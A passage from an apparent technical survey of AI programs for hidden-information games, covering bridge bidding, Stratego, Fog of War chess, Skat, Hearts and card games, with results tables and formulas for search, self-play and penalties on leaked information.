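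Suppose two partners score 1 if both choose red, 2 if both choose black and 0 otherwise, and both currently choose red. The first partner's switch to black contributes 0 − 1 = −1, because the second partner still chooses red. The second partner's switch then contributes 2 − 0 = 2. Together the switches gain 1, but a method that changed one partner's strategy at a time would reject the first switch.

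Joint policy search never makes the team worse in purely cooperative games, but bridge is not purely cooperative because the opponents can respond. With the search, the program beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per board, compared with 0.29 without it. Each figure has a standard error of 0.22, so the improvement could easily be luck unless the two results are closely correlated.

Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, trained a network to imitate WBridge5 and then improved it with search. The network trained only by imitation lost 0.11 IMPs per deal. To test how well the program worked with an unfamiliar partner, they substituted it for one of four copies of WBridge5. On one subset of deals, their best version gained 0.24 IMPs per deal in that role. They warned that their training included a model of WBridge5, so the program might be exploiting WBridge5's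 weaknesses instead of bidding well in general.

Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024) achieved a larger margin with standard methods in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*. They first trained their network on a million deals that WBridge5 had bid using Standard American, a simple system different from WBridge5's own. They then trained it further by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The table gives the results they collected.

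| System | Training | Boards | IMPs per board against WBridge5 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues, 2019 | Expert records, then self-play | 64 | +0.25 | not given |
| Gong and colleagues, 2019 | Self-play only | 64 | +0.41 | 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues, 2020 | Self-play with joint policy search | 1,000 | +0.63 | 0.22 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, 2020 | Imitation, then search | 10,000 | +0.85 | 0.05 |
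| Kita and colleagues, 2024 | Imitation, then self-play | 1,000 | +1.24 | 0.19 |

The lead of 0.39 over the 2020 result is about two standard errors. The two 64-board results are much weaker evidence. With the usual standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs per deal, a match of that length has a standard error of about 0.7, well above the 0.27 listed for Gong and colleagues. Kita and colleagues could not reproduce the claim that self-play alone is enough to beat WBridge5. Without the imitation stage, their program did not beat it even with twice as much self-play.

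In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models developed the bidding algorithms. Over five runs, bidding rules with search won 60.1 per cent of the time against the same rules without it. The win rate rose to 72.5 per cent with eight times the search budget, then fell to 66.5 per cent when the budget doubled again. One run produced rules that rewarded suit bids without an upper limit, so the program kept bidding up to grand slams, contracts to take all thirteen tricks, that it could not make. Even with search, it lost more than 5,000 points per board to WBridge5. This loss is in raw points, so it is not comparable with the IMP margins in the table.

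In all these tests except Yeh and Lin's, the opponents could bid too. A greater weakness is that the opponents apparently received no explanation of the network's bids, which a human pair would have been entitled to ask for. Kita and colleagues describe no step in which WBridge5 was given one, and their network's input contained only its own hand, the calls so far and the scoring conditions. The earlier matches appear to have worked in the same way. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the same network, trained with similar bids. WBridge5 had no such training, so some of the winning margin may come from bids that it misinterpreted.

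The training also did not directly reward a pair for revealing less. Rong and colleagues and Kita and colleagues both scored each contract with an open-card solver, so a pair got no credit for hiding a weak suit from the player on lead, as in GIB's bidding simulations. A network could still learn to withhold information that would help the opponents bid. But in Winkler's deal, the solver would find the club lead however East and West had bid, so a network trained on its scores would gain nothing in the card play by encrypting the question.

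## Games with too many hidden states to list, 2022–2026

A hold'em program can store a probability for each of the 1,326 hands a player might hold. In Stratego, a board wargame, a player's pieces can start in about 1.4 × 10^33 arrangements, and the opponent can't see which one was chosen. No program could store a probability for each arrangement, which rules out the public belief states used in the strongest poker search methods. Between 2022 and 2026, several programs nevertheless beat expert players at games of this size. Some learned a strategy strong enough to use without search, and others searched a small sample of the possible hidden states. Researchers have tried similar methods in card games, with mixed results.

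### Stratego by self-play alone

Each Stratego player sets up 40 pieces with their ranks hidden and tries to capture the other side's flag. When one piece attacks another, both players see the two ranks, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. A strong piece's rank therefore stays secret only until the piece fights.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego entirely by playing against itself. During play, its neural network takes the current position as input and outputs a probability for each move, without searching the game tree, which has about 10^535 nodes.

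Simple self-play tends to cycle when information is hidden. Suppose the hider in the colour-guessing game chooses red 60 per cent of the time, and the guesser names each colour equally often. After each round, both players multiply the probability of each colour by e^(q/2), where q is that colour's expected score against the opponent's current strategy, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The guesser begins to favour red, so the hider moves towards black. After seven updates the hider chooses red only 30 per cent of the time, twice as far from the equilibrium of 50 per cent as at the start. With further updates, the swings get even wider.

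DeepNash damps these swings by changing the reward. When the program takes action a, it receives

reward − η × ln[π(a) / ρ(a)]

where π(a) is the current probability of the action, ρ(a) is its probability under a fixed reference strategy, and η sets the size of the penalty. The program also receives whatever penalty its opponent pays, which keeps the game zero-sum. Training has three steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy.
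2. Train with the modified reward until the strategy settles down.
3. Make the result the new reference strategy, and repeat.

The penalty pulls each solution towards the reference, so early solutions are not equilibria of the original game. If the strategy and its reference eventually coincide, the logarithm is zero and the penalty disappears, so the strategy is an equilibrium of the original game.

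DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against people on the Gravon games platform. It also learned to hide information and to bluff, although the reward, as in poker, included nothing about secrecy. In one position it could have won a piece with its 9, the second-strongest rank, but it left the piece alone, probably because the attack would have revealed the 9. In another game it used a weak scout to chase an 8 as though the scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the scout with the spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the spy.

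Self-play without search has since produced a stronger result in another game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second result alone is weak evidence, because two equal players would produce a margin at least that wide about 6 per cent of the time.

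### Ataraxos

DeepNash still fell short of the best human Stratego players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presented Ataraxos, which far surpassed them by adding search. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report in Ars Technica, describes two neural networks. The first learned to choose moves over 163 million games of self-play. To keep it from cycling through the same strategies, the researchers allowed large changes of strategy early in training and only small ones later. The second, called a belief model, learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from how those pieces had moved.

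Before each move, Ataraxos takes three steps:

1. Use the belief model to sample plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. Play out the candidate moves in each sampled arrangement.
3. Choose a move according to the results.

Like the networks that guide sampling in Skat, the belief model lets the program spend its time on likely arrangements without calculating a probability for every possible one.

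Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief model, and cost a few thousand dollars in total. DeepNash used 1,024 specialised chips for two to three months, which the Ataraxos team estimated would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash also played about 34 times as many training games. Much of the reduction in cost came from a simulator that runs millions of moves a second on graphics processors.

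Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the players had been equally strong, a result at least that one-sided in the 16 decisive games would occur about once in 2,000 matches. According to Ataraxos's match archive, the program kept the same strategy throughout, and Niemeijer knew it would not adapt. He could therefore look for weaknesses in one game and exploit them in the next. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered this a large advantage. The match tested concealment better than a series against opponents who each play once, although 20 games still give one person few chances to find a flaw.

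InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship. The researchers applied the same design to two card games. It learned to play Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and beat the best programs at Dou Di Zhu.

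### How a search can keep its own secrets

A search that always plays the move with the best average result can reveal the player's cards. Suppose a program plays first in Kuhn's three-card poker, using the equilibrium in which it bets a jack one time in six and a king half the time. Betting and checking are then equally good with either card. If the search rates checking slightly higher with the jack and betting slightly higher with the king, the program will always check the jack and bet the king. It will then never bluff, which at least doubles its average loss against an alert opponent.

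Four of the five researchers who presented Ataraxos had helped develop a remedy two years earlier. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, described searches that make only a small correction to a trained strategy. The program samples hidden states that fit what it has seen and tries every action in each. Both sides then follow their trained strategies to the end of the game. If q(a) is the average result of action a, the new probability of that action is proportional to

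[π(a) × e^(ηq(a)) × ρ(a)^(ηα)]^(1/(1+ηα))

Here π is the trained strategy, ρ is a reference strategy, η is the step size and α is the strength of the pull towards the reference. In the colour game, with η and α both one half and a reference that chooses each colour equally often, seven updates take the hider from 60 per cent red to 45 per cent, instead of 30, and the swings then die away.

If random error in the samples makes betting the jack look 0.1 antes better than checking, the probability of bluffing rises from 16.7 to 18.1 per cent with η = 1 and no pull towards a reference. Always choosing the better-rated action would raise it to 100 per cent. The search can still correct real mistakes while staying close to a strategy that already mixes strong and weak hands.

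The simulated opponents follow a trained strategy that depends only on what an opponent could have seen, so a bluff can succeed in the simulation. In information set tree search, by contrast, the simulated opponents gradually learn the best replies to the program's real hand.

The search calculates only the decision the program actually faces, so it doesn't need a list of the other hands the program might hold. With any other hand, it would make the same kind of correction to the same trained strategy, so the overall effect is the same as updating every possible hand at once.

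Sokota and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that in cooperative games, if the value of each action is known exactly, a small enough policy update never makes the team do worse. In standard Hanabi, the method averaged 24.62 out of 25 points and took about two seconds per move. The best search based on public beliefs had the same score but took 180 seconds. In a version with seven cards per hand instead of five, where listing the possible states is impractical, the new method scored 24.28 and the best of the others scored 24.18.

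The evidence for two-player zero-sum games is experimental. The experiments used small versions of two board games with hidden pieces and added the search, with only ten sampled states, to a player who moved at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, exploitability fell from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in a hidden version of noughts and crosses. These figures are lower limits, because they were estimated by training an attacker, and a better attacker might win more.

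### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, players see only the opposing pieces they could capture. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays the game on a full-sized board. Obscuro explicitly models what each side knows but truncates that model.

A fact is *common knowledge* if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. The safe searches used in poker have to cover every position consistent with common knowledge. In Fog of War chess, a player may have a million possible positions to consider, which a computer can store. But in some of those positions the opponent might consider other positions possible, in which the player would consider still others, and the set the search must cover can reach 10^18 positions.

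A number game shows how Obscuro shortens the chain. Obscuro and an opponent receive consecutive numbers between 1 and 100, and each sees only their own. If Obscuro has 5, it knows that the opponent has 4 or 6. An opponent with 6 would think Obscuro might have 7, and if Obscuro had 7, it would think the opponent might have 8. The chain continues to both ends of the range, so a search based on common knowledge must include 99 deals. Obscuro removes a deal if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that deal out. This leaves six deals, in which Obscuro has 3, 5 or 7 and the opponent has a neighbouring number.

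The remaining positions are enough to make bluffing worthwhile, because the simulated opponent does not know which of them is real. The rule is not always safe in theory, since a removed position can affect the right decision. Each move has four steps:

1. Update the list of all positions that fit the program's observations, and sample up to a few hundred of them.
2. Combine the sample with the game tree from the previous move, and remove the positions that the rule excludes.
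3. Solve this game with a variant of CFR+ while extending the tree along promising lines. Estimate the value of new positions with the chess engine Stockfish, which assumes that both players see the whole board.
4. Choose at random from at most three of the most probable moves, or play the single most probable move if mixing does not appear safe.

Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4. It won 97 of 100 games against people with a wide range of ratings. The table shows the full program's score against versions that each lacked one feature, counting a draw as half a win.

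| Change to the opposing version | Games | Full program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler evaluation in place of Stockfish's | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| No limit on random choice between moves | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Some strategies carried over unchanged from the previous move | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore new moves at once | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| Equal weight for every starting position in the search | 10,000 | 53.3% |

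Limiting randomness helped a great deal in these matches, but the opposing versions were not trying to learn Obscuro's habits, so the results give little evidence of how predictable the program would be to someone who studied it for a long time. Zhang and Sandholm kept some randomness because an opponent who knew a fixed strategy could easily exploit it. Obscuro takes a small risk of losing its king to an early queen attack, although it won all 1,000 games against an opponent who moved at random.

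A similar search might work for parts of Skat and bridge, with an open-card solver in place of Stockfish. The possible deals would fit in memory for a Skat soloist or bridge declarer once play begins, but not during a bridge auction. For larger games, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the evaluation through self-play and using an opponent model to choose which positions to sample.

### Averaging over sampled states

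*MAPLE* (Li, Guei et al., 2026) brings AlphaZero's combination of tree search and neural networks to games with hidden pieces. Information set tree search reduces strategy fusion, but it samples a new state for every simulation, so the network would have to re-evaluate every position on the path.

MAPLE takes one sample of k states at the start and uses them all in a single tree. At each new position, the network evaluates every sampled state in which the moves so far are legal. The search then averages the values:

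v̄ = (1/|W|) × Σ v(w)

where W is the set of states that remain and v(w) is the network's estimate for state w. It averages the move probabilities in the same way. In the earlier two-world example of strategy fusion, moves a and b therefore each get a value of one half, as they do in information set tree search.

Another network selects the sample by comparing candidate states with the player's observations. It trains alongside the main network, so its estimates of which states are likely change as the program's play improves.

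Li and colleagues compared MAPLE with an earlier AlphaZero program that used separate trees. Against the same opponents, MAPLE won 88.5 per cent of games in Phantom Go, where players cannot see each other's stones, up from 59.0 per cent for the earlier program. In Dark Hex, the win rate rose from 67.9 to 82.2 per cent. MAPLE's network also takes as input which of a player's stones the opponent has discovered, so its estimates can depend on how much is still secret, unlike an open-card solver's score. But averaging over states does not by itself remove non-locality.

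Even plain sampling can be hard to beat when the game suits it. An opponent's hand and deck can be in about 2^101 different states in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game for programming competitions. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) found that the game has the features that Long and colleagues linked to good results for PIMC. Rubin's program samples possible hands and decks, tries complete turns, and uses a neural network to evaluate the position after the opponent's reply. It won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games against the champion program, ByteRL, which does not search. Without search, the same network won only 26.8 per cent.

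Rubin then trained attackers to exploit each program. The attackers eventually won about 90 per cent of games against ByteRL, but only 62 to 69 per cent against two versions of the searching program. One of those versions was almost exactly even with ByteRL in direct play, so evenly matched programs can differ widely in how easily they are exploited. The attacked versions knew the opponent's deck, which may have made them harder to exploit.

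### Predicting the next card instead of dealing hands

Douglas Rebstock and Christopher Solinas, whose earlier Skat programs had improved the sampling of deals, later tried searching without sampling the hidden hands. *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that treats a card game as a sequence of observations, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. The same type of neural network, a transformer, learns to predict what a player will see next.

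The program chooses a card by building a tree of possible sequences of play. Tree search selects the program's own cards, and the transformer generates cards the other players might play. The program searches without assuming a particular complete deal, so it cannot choose different plans for deals that look the same. The transformer sometimes generates an impossible sequence, such as one that no deal could have produced. The program can detect this at the end of a simulated game and then steers the search away from that line.

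The tests used Skat and Hearts, a game where players try to avoid winning hearts and the queen of spades. The method played against Kermit in Skat and against xinxin, which also uses PIMC, in Hearts. The table gives the average difference in points per hand.

| Game | Opponent | Transformer without search | Transformer with search | Time per turn with search | Opponent's time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
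| Hearts | xinxin | 0.95 better | 1.74 better | 25.6 s | 2.9 s |
| Skat | Kermit | 16.31 worse | 9.84 worse | 42 s | 0.55 s |

Search improved play in both games but ran much more slowly than PIMC. Rebstock and colleagues consider the result in Hearts a new record. In Skat, players whose training began with random play soon learned never to bid, because a deal that everyone passes scores zero and a badly chosen contract usually loses points. The researchers had to add games by the weak program XSkat to the initial training data. The matches against Kermit included bidding and discarding, so they do not show whether the new method plays the cards worse than PIMC.

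Search also improved the program's play in The Crew, a cooperative trick-taking game with 50 missions, but it still played worse than an average experienced player. Communication in The Crew helps everyone, so the game does not test whether the program can inform a partner without helping an opponent.

The transformer learns from games in which the other players could not see the program's hand. The simulated opponents can therefore make mistakes that an open-card solver would rule out, and the search can find plays that exploit those mistakes. But the simulated opponents' strategies are fixed, so they never adapt if the program always makes a certain play with a certain hand, whereas real opponents may eventually notice the pattern. Rebstock and colleagues therefore describe the search as a way to find a best response to fixed opponents, not an equilibrium.

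### Penalties for leaked information

All the programs above conceal information only when it improves their results. Another approach puts secrecy into the reward. In 2018 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained agents with a term based on *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a hidden card C and an action A, it is

I(C; A) = Σ P(c) × P(a | c) × log₂[P(a | c) / P(a)]

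where the sum covers every card c and every action a. The result is in bits. It is zero if the player acts the same way with every card, and at most one bit for a choice between betting and checking. Subtracting a multiple of it from the reward encourages an agent to hide its information, and adding it encourages the agent to signal. The agent needs no model of whoever is watching.

The same strategy can score very differently on mutual information and exploitability. The table compares four opening strategies for the first player in Kuhn's three-card poker, assuming the best possible play after a check.

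| Cards the first player bets | Information revealed (bits) | Exploitability (antes per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One jack in three and every king | 0.685 | 0 |
| Every king and nothing else | 0.918 | 1/18 |
| Every card | 0 | 5/18 |

In the second row, the player bets 4/9 of all hands. The uncertainty in the action is 0.991 bits when the card is unknown and an average of 0.306 bits when it is known, so the action reveals the difference, 0.685 bits, about the card. This strategy is still part of an equilibrium and is as safe as never betting.

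Betting every card reveals nothing about the first player's card, but it is the worst of the four strategies. The opponent can profit without learning anything from the bet, by folding the jack and calling with the queen or king. The first player then loses an average of 1/3 per hand, compared with 1/18 in equilibrium.

In Kuhn poker, a small penalty on revealed information would simply favour the equilibrium that never bets, but in Ponssard's game of high and low cards, the best strategy has to reveal something. Raising by 2 with every high card and two thirds of low cards reveals 0.191 bits and wins an average of 5/6. Raising by 2 with every card reveals nothing and wins 1/2. If the penalty is more than about 1.75 units per bit, the second strategy scores higher, even though it wins 1/3 of a unit less per deal.

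This kind of penalty treats every bit of revealed information alike, even if the opponent cannot use it. For example, a bridge defender who plays the queen from queen-jack three times in four reveals information that declarer cannot use. A useful penalty would have to depend on the decisions that the information could change, and the expected payoff already measures this.

In partnership games, a penalty on leaked information also has to distinguish the partner from the opponents. Suppose a bridge player's bid encrypts a yes-or-no answer with a key that only the two partners know, and both answers and both keys are equally likely. The partner learns one bit about the answer from the bid, and the opponents learn nothing. The penalty is correctly zero if it measures only what someone without the key could learn. If it also conditions on the key, it wrongly counts one bit as leaked.
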